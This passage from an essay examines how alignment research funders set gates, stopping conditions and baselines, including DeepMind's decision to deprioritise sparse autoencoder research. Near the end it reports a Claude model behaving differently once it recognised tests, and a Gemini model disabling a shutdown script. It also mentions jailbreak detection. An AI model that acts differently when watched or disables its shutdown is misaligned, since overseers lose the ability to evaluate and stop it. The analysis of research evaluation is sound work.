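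Ammann had worked on the programme since before it began and took part in the conversation that led to the cancellation. Safeguarded AI therefore avoided having a successor who didn't understand the projects she inherited, but it also missed the chance for an outsider to question the new plan. Almost everything public about the decision comes from ARIA itself, and its interview doesn't cover the quality of the applications, so it's unclear how much weak applications contributed to Dalrymple's expectation that he would select nobody.

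### Eight-week sprints

After the pivot, ARIA made its stages much shorter. Its £20m cybersecurity call of May 2026 offered three to six "blue teams" about £2.5m to £3.5m each. Each blue team builds security software and proves mathematically that it has certain properties. One independent "red team" then tries to break every blue team's work.

The teams work in eight-week sprints. A blue team spends six weeks building and verifying its software, and a red team, which can watch this work, then attacks the software for a week. In the last week, the blue team studies the red team's report, meets ARIA's programme team and proposes a new target, which the programme team must approve. Projects can run from September 2026 to November 2027, which allows at most eight sprints.

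ARIA chose eight-week cycles because it doesn't know how quickly AI systems will get better at writing proofs. Under the 2025 plan, the winner would have had to predict two years of progress when it applied. Now a blue team only has to choose a sensible target for the next eight weeks and can choose a harder one afterwards, so a wrong forecast should waste weeks of work instead of years.

ARIA says it will judge the blue teams on, among other things, how precise their specifications are, how well their software survives the attacks, and whether anyone is likely to use it. It might give more money to a team that is ready for wider deployment, but its description of the sprints includes no rule for ending a team's funding. The review is mostly for deciding what to do next, much like the conversations ARPA-E's managers had with teams that missed or easily met their targets.

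ARIA planned to tell the first successful applicants by the end of July and start work on 1 September. In late 2026, it was still promising on its updated programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, to announce them "in the coming months". It had also started accepting applications from more blue teams in quarterly batches. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, the next cut-off was 31 October, decisions were due on 30 November, and ARIA might make no awards in a given cycle. There is no public information on whether any team has completed a sprint.

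The new design would be difficult to copy for conceptual alignment research because it depends on mathematical proofs being easy to check. A small program can verify a proof in the same way whether a person or an unreliable AI system wrote it. The effort required is also easy to compare. Engineers needed about 27 person-years to verify 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, so verifying a similar component in six weeks would be an obvious achievement.

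Some judgement is still needed, because a proof shows that software meets its specification, but the specification may leave out something important. ARIA pays for a red team for this reason, and whether the team manages to break in can provide fairly clear evidence too. A manager funding a new theory of how AI systems form goals has no proof checker to run and nothing for a red team to attack after six weeks.

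The most conceptual research in Safeguarded AI is in the tooling area, where theorists want one mathematical language that can describe everything from software to clinical trials. Even this work can be partly tested, because Ammann's thesis lists systems that the language should be able to describe. ARIA left the tooling contracts unchanged when it reorganised the programme. The eight-week sprints apply only to the cybersecurity projects, so they don't show how ARIA would decide whether to stop the theorists' work.

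The pivot to cybersecurity also moved the programme away from alignment. The original plan was to let people use AI systems they didn't trust, which is close to what researchers worried about an AI takeover want. Better software defences would help with many threats, but those researchers could fairly object that the programme became easier to manage partly by switching to an easier problem. Dalrymple said one reason for choosing cybersecurity was that information technology has much faster feedback loops.

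### Three other ways to divide the money

Three other programmes fund alignment research, or work close to it, in quite different ways. All three seem to make their main funding decision before the research starts, and none has published criteria for continuing a project. The table compares them with ARIA's cybersecurity call.

| Programme | Size of one project | Who chooses projects | Who decides on continuation |
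|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI (cybersecurity) | £2.5m–£3.5m, 10–15 months | ARIA's programme director, with expert reviewers | ARIA's team approves targets every eight weeks; no public rule for stopping |
| AICRAFT | Two weeks, 60 or more hours of engineering | AE Studio | AE Studio recommends pilots to DARPA |
| AI Forge | Up to $1.5m in the first cycle, 12 months | A Governing Council | Not public |
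| Alignment Project | At most £450,000 on average | UK AISI, with expert reviewers and a moderation board | Not public |

### AICRAFT's two-week pilots

AICRAFT is one of DARPA's seedling projects. AE Studio, the company that runs it, thinks many alignment researchers have more ideas than they have time to test. It planned to choose six researchers and give each an engineering team for two weeks. Each researcher would spend about four hours on the pilot and receive $1,000, while the engineers ran the experiments and wrote a report.

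Applications closed in March 2026. Applicants described their idea in 500 words, and AE Studio wanted them to be able to say what evidence they would look for in two weeks. This let researchers choose the evidence, as ARIA did when it asked applicants for metrics. AE Studio chose the researchers itself, looking for ideas that could matter a great deal for alignment and that nobody else was likely to test. It declined to be more specific because it hoped for a wide range of approaches.

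AE Studio would recommend promising pilots to DARPA for a three-month extension if the researcher was available, but it didn't publish a standard for "promising". It would also be judging its own engineers' work and would presumably carry out any extension, so it had a reason to be generous. When a prospective applicant asked who would decide whether to expand AICRAFT itself, AE Studio replied that it was evaluating the proposals but didn't say who would decide on the expansion.

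AE Studio said a pilot should provide early evidence for a risky idea or prove it wrong quickly. Two weeks may be enough to find early evidence but is often too short to prove an idea wrong. Suppose an idea has a 20 per cent chance of being good, and a two-week pilot produces an encouraging result for 30 per cent of good ideas and, by luck, for 10 per cent of bad ones. An encouraging result raises the chance that the idea is good to 43 per cent, but a discouraging one lowers it only to 16 per cent. DARPA would have a reason to extend a project after an encouraging pilot, but a researcher would have little reason to abandon her idea after a discouraging one.

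A discouraging pilot is more informative if good ideas rarely fail the test. If a good idea passed 80 per cent of the time, a failure would leave a 5 per cent chance that the idea was good. AICRAFT therefore suits an idea that makes a definite prediction about existing models better than one that needs months of thought before anyone can test it. A researcher who hasn't yet worked out what to measure would have trouble writing the application.

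The pilots might still be useful to DARPA even if all six ideas failed, since the seedling also tests whether researchers can hand over most of the work. But to learn that, DARPA would have to work out whether an idea failed because it was bad or because a busy researcher and engineers new to alignment misunderstood each other. As of late 2026, neither DARPA nor AE Studio seems to have published the pilots' results or announced an extension.

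### AI Forge and its changing challenges

AI Forge funds much longer projects. DARPA and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) developed it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that works with AI companies on testing and standards. NSF wants the research to make AI more reliable in high-stakes settings, easier for its operators to understand, and harder to attack. These aims overlap with alignment, though the agencies care mainly about national security.

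The agencies began by listing problems in consultation with eight frontier AI companies and more than fifteen chief AI officers from defence and intelligence organisations. The June 2026 list had 15 challenges in interpretability, control and robustness, according to *AI Forge*, the website of GovSignals, which runs the programme's online platform. DARPA (2026) plans to revise the challenges every six months to guide the teams it funds.

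Each cycle, a university can submit one proposal to AI Forge, addressing one challenge. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, Riverside Research administers the competition and passes the proposals to a Governing Council, which invites some teams to a pitch day and chooses the winners. The winners receive 12-month awards and demonstrate their results to the Council at the end. In the first cycle, a project's total budget could not exceed $1.5m.

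AI Forge has a DARPA programme manager, Matthew Marge, but the Council makes the final choice of teams. A council may be less willing than a single manager to back a proposal that divides experts, although more agencies might use the results if they helped select the research. GovSignals lists more than a dozen government sponsors but doesn't say who sits on the Council or how it votes.

The published process includes no go/no-go decision halfway through a project. A team can therefore spend a year on an idea without having to produce an early success, which should encourage exploration if the grant agreement doesn't add gates. It is unclear what the final demonstration leads to. The Council may use it to award more money, but the only route GovSignals describes is to apply again in a later cycle. Universities that don't win can also return with a revised idea, provided it fits one of the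 new challenges.

The changing list may put more pressure on teams than a formal gate would. DARPA will usually revise it twice during a 12-month project. The first revision came quickly, and GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* listed nine challenges in four areas before 23 October 2026. The new area, assurance, includes verifying the scientific work of AI systems that know more than human experts. DARPA may have merged some of the old challenges instead of dropping them, but first-cycle winners had written their proposals for the June list.

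Frequent revision would have helped ARIA, whose plans went out of date in about two years, but it could harm slow research. A team that needs a year to develop a theory may find that its problem is no longer on the list by the time of its final demonstration. DARPA hasn't published a rule for this. The team might be free to finish, or the programme manager might ask it to work on something newer.

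DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses to the agency's initial request for information from universities. In August 2026, GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. The first cycle had closed by autumn, but DARPA's programme page still named no winners in October.

### Sixty grants from the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, started the Alignment Project in July 2025. Its backers include ARIA, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, UK AISI announced the first awards and put the programme's total funding at £27m. If the first 60 projects used all of it, they would average £450,000 each. ARIA had planned to give one organisation enough to fund 40 projects of that size.

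More than 800 teams applied. UK AISI assessed each proposal for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped those teams improve their budgets, plans and explanations of how the work would help with alignment. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 received funding. That was at most 7.5 per cent of all applicants and about 59 per cent of shortlisted teams.

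This staged selection cost UK AISI much less than funding all 101 teams for a few months would have, but it also gave UK AISI less information, because the reviewers saw only proposals. A shortlisted team could explain better why its idea might work without learning anything new about whether it does. ARIA's first phase had the same limitation, which mattered more there because ARIA meant to use the phase to choose one winner, whereas UK AISI can tolerate being wrong about many of its 60.

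UK AISI's portfolio ranges from measurable to conceptual work. One Stanford project will test whether a new method of training AI models converges faster at a larger scale, a result that supporters and critics of the method could both check. In another, economists will try to build a general framework for designing the rules around AI systems. The same milestone would make little sense for both. UK AISI could set separate milestones for each project, but its announcement doesn't mention any, or whether a project can lose its funding partway through.

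Funding many projects also doesn't fully protect UK AISI from mistakes in selection, because all 60 passed the same five criteria. If "actionability" led reviewers to prefer work with an obvious next step, they may have rejected good conceptual proposals in every discipline. UK AISI could check whether conceptual proposals were rejected more often than others with similar scores for innovation and team ability. It hasn't published the figures outsiders would need to check this themselves.

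UK AISI has also not published who will decide on renewals or what criteria they will use, and there seem to be no results yet for the group as a whole. UK AISI planned to open a second round in summer 2026, which could act as an informal gate if teams from the first round can apply again. But most of the first projects would have been running for only a few months, so reviewers would be comparing early results, which might be disappointing, with new proposals that had not yet been tested.

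## How can a funder decide to continue or stop without agreed metrics?

UK AISI, ARIA and DARPA all fund alignment research, but none of them has published a rule for deciding when to stop a conceptual project. A funder could still pay teams to remove uncertainty, agree stopping conditions in advance, test the assumptions behind the programme, record expert judgements, including their disagreements, or compare a favoured method with a simpler one. All five methods need less agreement than a metric does, because people only have to accept that a piece of evidence bears on one decision.

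### Gates on uncertainty

Most funding agreements reward a team for finishing tasks. In *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt advises researchers to order their tasks by how quickly each one yields information. He used to begin with the easy parts of a project, then find an obstacle in the hard part that ruined the plan, and have to throw away the easy work too.

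For a project whose parts must all succeed, he suggests ranking the parts by their failure rate:

Failure rate = ln(1 / p) / T

Here p is the chance that a part succeeds and T is the time it takes. The researcher starts with the part that has the highest rate. The formula assumes that a doomed task's failure can become apparent at any moment. If failures show up only at the end, she should instead compare how much time each order would save on average, which may change the best order. In one of Steinhardt's examples, a 30-minute task has a 90 per cent chance of success and a four-hour task has a 40 per cent chance. The formula narrowly favours starting with the long task, but the time-saved calculation favours the short one.

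The order matters more when the tasks differ a lot in length and risk. Suppose a team needs nine months to build a collection of test cases, with a 90 per cent chance of success, and three months to find a definition that survives obvious counterexamples, with a 50 per cent chance. If it starts with the definition, it will work for 7.5 months on average before it finishes or fails. If it starts with the test cases, the average is 11.7 months. An ordinary milestone would encourage the team to start with the test cases, because they give it something to deliver.

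At a gate of this kind, the programme manager decides whether work to resolve the next doubt is worth funding. She looks for results from tests that could have gone either way, such as a search for counterexamples or a simulation. Steinhardt also recommends measuring a "ceiling" by cheating on one component. For example, if a safety plan relies on detecting hidden goals, a team could mimic a perfect detector by labelling the models that have them. If the plan still fails with those labels, the team doesn't need to build the detector.

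Some evidence from outside AI suggests that paying for information works. *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of laboratories that determine protein structures, estimated by simulation that the laboratories would have produced substantially less if they had never explored. But those laboratories could see whether each attempt had produced a structure, which makes it much easier to learn from exploring.

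This kind of gate fails if the manager rewards any fall in uncertainty. If early results raise a project's chance of success from 10 to 50 per cent, the outcome becomes more uncertain, yet the project is far more attractive. The manager should therefore ask whether the evidence could have changed her decision. She also has to rely on rough guesses, often the team's own. Steinhardt admits that nobody can estimate these probabilities well, and he warns that one failed experiment may cover only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry out an idea.

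### Stopping conditions written in advance

A team can also state, before it has results to defend, what would make it stop. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains how the company's interpretability team does this for exploratory work. The researchers set a time limit at the start, usually aiming for two weeks. When it expires, they talk to somebody outside the project and look for a proxy task, an objective test on current models that would show whether their insight is real. If they can't find one, they stop. They may extend the limit, but recommend doing so only once.

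Researchers at DeepMind apply the condition to themselves. In a funded project, the team and the manager would write it together, and the manager would apply it by checking only whether a named thing has happened by a named date. People who disagree about the project's value can therefore still agree on whether it has met the condition.

The obvious danger is setting the date too early. Suppose good ideas take six weeks on average to show their first sign of promise, with the same chance of showing it each day until they do. A two-week limit would catch 28 per cent of them, and one two-week extension would raise that to 49 per cent, but the other half would still be stopped wrongly.

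DeepMind describes a project in which researchers supervised by Jack Lindsey, who leads a team at Anthropic, tried to work out what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. They tried things for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a pattern in the model's internal activity that seemed to correspond to the character. They thought of objective tests only after finding it, such as whether strengthening the pattern made the model harder to manipulate. DeepMind accepts that the project might have failed if the researchers had looked for such tests from the start. It thinks Lindsey's team can work under looser rules because it has early access to new models and unusually good research taste. A funder can check a team's access to models much more easily than its research taste.

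DeepMind also says that its limit can be read as a reminder to check in after two weeks, and that research with slower feedback needs longer. An agreement should state whether the project ends on a given date or is only discussed then, because a team that doesn't find out until the date arrives will reasonably feel cheated.

### Testing the programme's assumptions

Some reasons for stopping apply to every team in a programme at once, as ARIA found when it cancelled its £18m award. A funder can look for these reasons by listing the beliefs the programme depends on, with an observation that would contradict each belief and a date for checking it. The agency's director should decide whether the programme continues, because the programme manager wrote its thesis and will probably be attached to it.

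DeepMind's interpretability team has published part of such a list. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years because it thinks artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) may arrive soon. It says that people who are confident this will happen much later won't share all its urgency, so a large change in the forecast would be a reason to revisit the plan.

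A funder could also test some of the assumptions that Arb Research lists for alignment agendas. For example, "unlearning" removes dangerous knowledge from a trained model, and the case for it is that this is much cheaper than training a new model without the knowledge. Arb also lists research into whether unlearning can be reversed. A funder could agree to stop funding an unlearning method if outsiders repeatedly restored the knowledge with a day's extra training.

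Testing assumptions is worthwhile partly because programmes usually need several to hold. If a programme depends on five independent assumptions, each 80 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all five hold is only 33 per cent. Steinhardt's advice applies here too, so the director should begin with assumptions that are easy to test and likely to be false.

However, the most important assumptions in alignment are often about systems that don't exist yet, so no observation during the programme will settle them. The list may also leave out the assumption that turns out to matter. And confidence in an assumption can fall so gradually that it never triggers the written test, in which case the director will need to use her judgement anyway.

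### Recording what experts disagree about

A funder that relies on expert judgement can learn more from it by keeping each reviewer's opinion. Before any discussion, each reviewer privately writes down her estimate of the project's chance of success, her reasons, and a result that would change her mind. The reviewers then discuss the project and may revise their estimates. The manager decides after seeing the average, the spread, and the reasons.

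Suppose continuing a project costs £4m and success would be worth £12m. The project is then worth continuing only if its chance of success is above 33 per cent. If five reviewers all put the chance at 30 per cent, the manager should stop.

Suppose the five estimates are 5, 5, 10, 60 and 70 per cent. The average is still 30 per cent, but the reviewers' reasons show that they disagree about one question, whether a result on small models will hold for large ones. The two optimists think it will, and on average they put the chance of success at 65 per cent. If there is a 40 per cent chance that they're right, an experiment that settled the question would be worth up to £1.52m, because the funder would pay £4m for an expected £7.8m if they were right and stop if they were wrong. A manager who saw only the average would end the project when she should first fund that experiment.

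The 40 per cent is the share of reviewers who took one view, two in five, and it could easily differ from the actual odds. The calculation also requires a test that both camps accept. If they disagree about what alignment is, no experiment on large models will settle the dispute, and the manager will still have to choose a side.

A manager can also use disagreement as an excuse to continue a project, because in a field with several schools she can nearly always find somebody who likes it. She should therefore require the dissenter to name an affordable test, and pay for that test rather than the whole next stage.

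Frank and Brown recommend that ARPA agencies hold consistent postmortems covering what worked, what didn't and what later researchers should consider. An agency could check its reviewers' forecasts at the same time, as Russell recommends it do with its managers' predictions.

### DeepMind tests sparse autoencoders

A manager deciding whether to invest more in a favoured method can also compare it with a simple baseline, on a task that people care about for reasons unrelated to the method. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did this in March 2025 to decide the future of its own research on sparse autoencoders.

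When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to rebuild this list by adding together a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers train it to keep two things small:

Loss = reconstruction error + λ × (a measure of how many dictionary items are active)

The constant λ sets the balance between accuracy and using few items, called latents. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to a concept a person can understand, such as a question mark or a threat. But nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model, so researchers mostly tracked how well an SAE rebuilt the activations with a given number of active latents, although improvement on this measure didn't necessarily improve understanding.

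Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the team's test and its decision in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They reasoned that if SAEs would one day help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, SAEs should already make something new possible. They looked for an objectively measurable task that other people cared about and where SAEs might have an advantage. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts disguised by jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safety training).

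The baseline was a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and classifies the prompt as harmful if the total is high enough. The SAE probe could use only one or a few latents. Smith and colleagues expected it to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that uses a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

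They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. Four jailbreaks appeared in training, and two others appeared only in the test. The researchers also made some harmless requests look harmful, for instance by asking the model to put dangerous-looking text into capitals.

The linear probe was almost perfect on unfamiliar prompts. Given a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one, it scores the harmful one higher about 99.9 per cent of the time or more. A probe that used a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data properly. With around 20 latents, the SAE probe did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what the team had predicted. Retraining the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap. Some relevant information also seems to have been lost in the SAE's reconstruction, since a linear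 probe trained on the reconstruction did worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations.

The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was detecting question marks, which worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers fixed the data before running the final comparison, so the probe that outperformed the SAEs had also benefited from them. They thought they could have found the problem in other ways, given more time.

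### How the team reached its decision

Smith and colleagues didn't think one failed test justified a change of direction, so they also gave weight to other negative results, including work on making models forget information and on steering their behaviour. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at first looked promising for finding bad data and accidental patterns, but simpler methods then achieved similar results. Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a great advance, convincing cases where they beat a baseline shouldn't be so hard to find.

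Several weak results can matter when taken together. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that SAEs are a major advance or a modest tool, and that a negative result is 1.5 times as likely if they are a modest tool. One negative result lowers her confidence in a major advance from 50 to 40 per cent, and four independent negative results lower it to about 16 per cent. But the actual results weren't fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, two of DeepMind's researchers, also co-wrote the five-author study by Kantamneni and colleagues.

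The team decided to put fundamental SAE research aside for now and work on other subjects, such as the differences between versions of a model. It kept SAEs as a tool and said others should keep working on the limitations of SAEs. It would consider returning to this research if it found a particularly important and tractable direction, or if someone made significant progress on the core problems. These conditions are sensible but vague enough that two people could easily disagree about whether they have been met.

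In its later account, the DeepMind team criticizes its own earlier research more than it criticizes SAEs. The team says it spent much of 2024 on the method and learned little about its main question in the first six months after an influential early paper, because it was improving reconstruction when it should have been trying tasks. It doubts that it could have reached a confident decision without those tasks. A gate after those six months, with a task and a baseline chosen at the start, might have saved much work.

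This project was unusually easy to stop because the researchers judged their own method, kept their jobs and moved to subjects they found more promising. A team facing the end of its grant has much less reason to choose a strong baseline.

### Was the test too narrow or too early?

One commenter on the post thought the comparison was unfair to SAEs. A linear probe learns from examples that people have labelled, so it is close to the ideal tool for finding a concept people have already defined. An SAE looks for concepts without labels. If the model uses its own slightly different idea of harm, an SAE could represent that idea correctly and still do worse than the probe. The commenter suggested trying to predict what the model would do, such as whether it would refuse a request.

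The team had anticipated part of this objection. It had chosen unfamiliar prompts because it expected them to favour SAEs, and its prediction was wrong. But it also admitted that it was no longer sure even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on this task. This weakens the result, because failure on a task is weaker evidence against a method if there was little reason to expect success. The people running a gate should debate what a failure would mean before they see the results.

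Sam Marks raised a different objection in the comments. He guessed that only about 35 per cent of the value of interpretability comes from finding problems that nobody anticipated, and he suspected that the DeepMind researchers put it close to 100 per cent. He thought most of the value was in controlling how a model reasons when nobody can collect data that isolates the unwanted reasoning. For example, Marks and his colleagues had used an SAE to remove the influence of gender from a classifier that guesses people's occupations, without any examples labelled by gender. A fair baseline would also have to work without those labels, which rules out the linear probe that won DeepMind's test. Marks conceded that a simple method based on deleting words had also done well on his task, so the task was easier than he had thought.

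If DeepMind had been a funder, recording his estimate of 35 per cent beside the team's own would have been useful. The two sides mostly agreed on the experimental results but disagreed about which uses of interpretability matter, and that disagreement suggests what to test next.

It was also hard to know whether the test came too early. Smith and colleagues said it is extremely difficult to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one, and noted that a recent change in training had reduced one of the known problems. This is a good reason for the field as a whole not to abandon a method, but a weaker reason for any one team to keep working on it, since the same could be said of almost every method that currently performs worse than its baseline.

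### Sparse autoencoders since 2025

Nine months after its decision, the same team released a large new set of SAEs. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 family of open models, and repeats that the team has deprioritised fundamental research on them. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) says the release responded to a surge of research that used SAEs to study how models work. The new SAEs included a version of the training change that Smith and colleagues had found encouraging. The decision therefore stopped one line of research without ending the method. A funder could similarly pay for people to use a tool but not for attempts to perfect it.

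Later comparisons mostly support the team's view that SAEs are poor at tasks for which people have labelled data. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that simple probes often match or beat SAEs on such tasks, and that SAEs' clearest advantage is discovering features without labels. DeepMind's own example is from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had stopped misbehaving because it recognised the tests. When Anthropic's researchers reduced this awareness by subtracting a pattern from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0 to about 8 per cent. They found the best pattern by comparing one pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better.

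Recent work also casts doubt on whether SAEs find a model's real concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of the known features in artificial data. Such figures depend heavily on the set-up. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes another artificial test, in which one type of SAE recovered 98.4 per cent of the features when it could use 20 at a time and 23.4 per cent when it could use 50.

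Lamsiyah and colleagues surveyed 138 studies and found that conclusions about usefulness vary with the task, the baseline and the information each method receives. On a benchmark for controlling which language a model answers in, a simple method scored 84.5 and the version using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) scored 42.3, although the two used different layers. On classification, SAEs do well against a weak baseline but lose much of their advantage against a stronger one. A funder who lets the team choose its own baseline may therefore learn very little from the comparison.

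The March 2025 decision still looks reasonable, but even a well-chosen task can become misleading. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reviews DeepMind's new approach and supports it, but objects that the approach doesn't explain how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal.

Conceptual projects often have no competing method to compare against, but they can still have a baseline, such as what a competent researcher could work out in a week with existing ideas. DeepMind's researchers used one when they investigated why a Gemini model sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. Before trying anything sophisticated, they read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it clearly that shutdown took priority, it always complied. A project to explain that behaviour with a new theory of AI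 goals would have had to explain more than this simple investigation did.

### A specimen gate for 18 months of conceptual work

An agreement with the hypothetical team from earlier, which is studying how safety tests can share weak points, could use all five methods.

| Part of the agreement | Terms |
|---|---|
| Question | Can a method predict how often two safety tests will miss the same dangerous model? |
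| Evidence due at month 6 | A definition of a "shared weak point" that outsiders can apply; the strongest counterexample the team has found; a list of the method's assumptions, with the most doubtful first |
| Evidence due at month 12 | Predictions, fixed in advance, of how often pairs of tests will both miss a planted objective, compared with two simple baselines |
| Stopping condition at month 6 | Outsiders twice fail to apply the definition consistently |
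| Stopping condition at month 12 | The method does no better than the baselines, and no reviewer can name an affordable test that might change the decision |
| What the team may change without permission | The mathematics, the order of the work, who does it, and the use of up to a fifth of the budget |
| What needs the manager's written consent | The question, the baselines, the reviewers, the dates and the stopping conditions |

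At month 6, somebody outside the team writes 12 short cases, each describing two safety tests. Three reviewers from different schools read the team's definition and separately decide whether the tests in each case share a weak point. Three other reviewers judge the same cases without the definition, because people might agree on easy cases anyway. The team passes if all three reviewers with the definition agree on at least nine cases and they agree more often than the group without it.

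If the reviewers were guessing, all three would agree on a given case a quarter of the time, and they would reach the target of nine cases only about once in 2,500 attempts. With a good definition, they might agree on 80 per cent of cases, but they would still miss the target about 21 per cent of the time by chance. The funding agreement therefore allows a second attempt with new cases, and the chance of missing both times is about 4 per cent. The reviewers could also agree and be wrong, so passing at month 6 only shows that the team has defined something other people can use.

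The planted objectives at month 12 let reviewers check the team's method against more than opinion. They can compare its predictions with two simple baselines. The first assumes that tests fail independently, so if two tests each miss 20 per cent of dangerous models, 4 per cent should get past both. The second assumes that every pair of tests overlaps in its failures as much as the average pair did on some practice models. If the team's more elaborate method can't beat these baselines, the team probably hasn't understood why tests fail together. The method might still be right about future systems that differ from the practice models, in which case the gate would produce a false stop. The reviewers can prevent this only if one of them can think of a better test.

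The manager makes both decisions, and a colleague who had no part in choosing the team writes a separate opinion before hearing hers. Every six months, the agency's director checks two assumptions behind the project: that AI developers still rely on several tests at once, and that a commercial AI system can't answer the question equally well in a week. If either is false, the director can end the project even if the team has done nothing wrong.

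A proof that no such method can exist would count as an answer. A team that stops early for this or any other reason keeps three months of funding to write up what it learned, which should make it less inclined to hide bad news.

A more abstract project, such as a new theory of what goals are, would have nothing to test on planted objectives. Its manager could still ask whether outsiders can use the definitions and whether anyone has found a counterexample, but she would have much weaker grounds for stopping the project at month 12. She might do better to make the month-12 review advisory and decide at the end of the grant.

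### Fashion and personal loyalty

Every method here leaves someone to decide, and critics can reasonably object that the decision will follow fashion and friendship. Alignment is a small field, so a manager will know many of the people she funds and may find a former colleague's excuses more convincing than a stranger's. Reviewers may prefer whatever the leading laboratories are working on. DeepMind's researchers speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, and they admit that interpretability researchers, themselves included, are biased towards exciting techniques. Their move away from SAEs may also have started a fashion, since other researchers pay attention to what a well-known team abandons.

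Using a metric doesn't remove bias from the decision, because people choose the metric and can become attached to it. SAE researchers had a precise and widely used measure in 2024, but by DeepMind's account they put a lot of work into it and learned little about whether SAEs were useful. Comparison with a strong baseline did more to overcome researchers' preferences. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how researchers who "really wanted SAEs to win" kept seeing early successes disappear when they tried hard to find a better competitor. They were as partial as any programme manager, but they had set up a comparison that SAEs could lose, and they published the negative result.

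A funder can create similar conditions by setting the test before the results arrive, having someone outside the project choose the baseline, and publishing the reasons for each decision. A manager who wants to protect a friend then has to publicly override a condition she signed.

Records alone will catch favouritism slowly. Suppose a manager continues nine out of ten projects run by former colleagues and five out of ten run by strangers. Even if she treated everybody alike, a gap at least this large in her colleagues' favour would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time, and her colleagues' projects might also be better. An agency could take years to collect these 20 decisions, so it should give the decision to someone else whenever the manager has worked closely with the team. In some parts of alignment research, it may struggle to find anyone who is both independent and able to understand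 the work.

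## Do milestones in alignment research become gameable or arbitrary?

A milestone is gameable if a team can pass it without advancing the goal, and arbitrary if its threshold has no known relation to the goal. A written stopping condition makes it harder for a manager to protect a friend, but a team that signs one also knows exactly what it must produce to keep its money, and may produce that without making progress.

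A milestone can be gameable or arbitrary without being both. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, retell a possibly untrue story about British officials in colonial India who offered a reward for dead cobras. Some people bred cobras to kill them and collect the money. Counting dead cobras wasn't arbitrary, since killing a wild cobra did leave one fewer, but it was easy to game.

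Suppose a manager asks for an auditing tool that finds 60 per cent of the objectives planted in models the team has never seen, and an outsider runs the test. The result would be hard to fake, but the threshold would still be arbitrary, because nobody knows whether a tool that scores 60 per cent would make a future AI system any safer than one that scores 50.

### What gaming costs at a gate

In the earlier example, a project had a 10 per cent chance of a £60m success, and its two stages cost £1m and £4m. A gate that passed 80 per cent of good projects and 20 per cent of bad ones made the project worth £2.76m, compared with £1m with no gate. Suppose that teams with bad projects learn how to pass, so that 80 per cent of them now get through:

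0.1 × 0.8 × £56m − 0.9 × 0.8 × £4m − £1m = £0.6m

The funder would now do better with no gate at all. The break-even point is a false-pass rate of about 69 per cent.

At 80 per cent, good and bad projects pass equally often, so the review is as uninformative as the coin toss described earlier. The manager probably won't notice, because the overall pass rate has risen from 26 to 80 per cent, which makes the programme look successful.

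Teams with good projects may learn the same tricks. If 95 per cent of good projects and 80 per cent of bad ones pass, the value recovers to £1.44m, because the funder stops fewer good projects by mistake. But if the time spent on these tricks lowers every project's chance of success from 10 to 8 per cent, the value falls to £0.31m.

### Effort moves towards the measured task

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why even an honest team might lose that time. In their model, an agent divides effort among several tasks, and an employer who can't see the effort pays according to imperfect signals of it. With one signal, the contract is:

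Pay = fixed wage + α × measured performance

A larger α gives the agent a stronger incentive but also exposes the agent to more luck, a drawback economists already knew about. Holmstrom and Milgrom added another, which arises when the agent has more than one task. If the agent cares only about the total amount of effort, a higher reward for one task pulls effort away from the others. The employer could restore the balance by rewarding the other tasks too, but only if it can measure them. The harder they are to measure, the weaker the incentive on the measurable task should be, and the best contract may be a fixed wage even when one task can be measured well.

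Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving her pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating, but the problem the critics feared could arise without any cheating.

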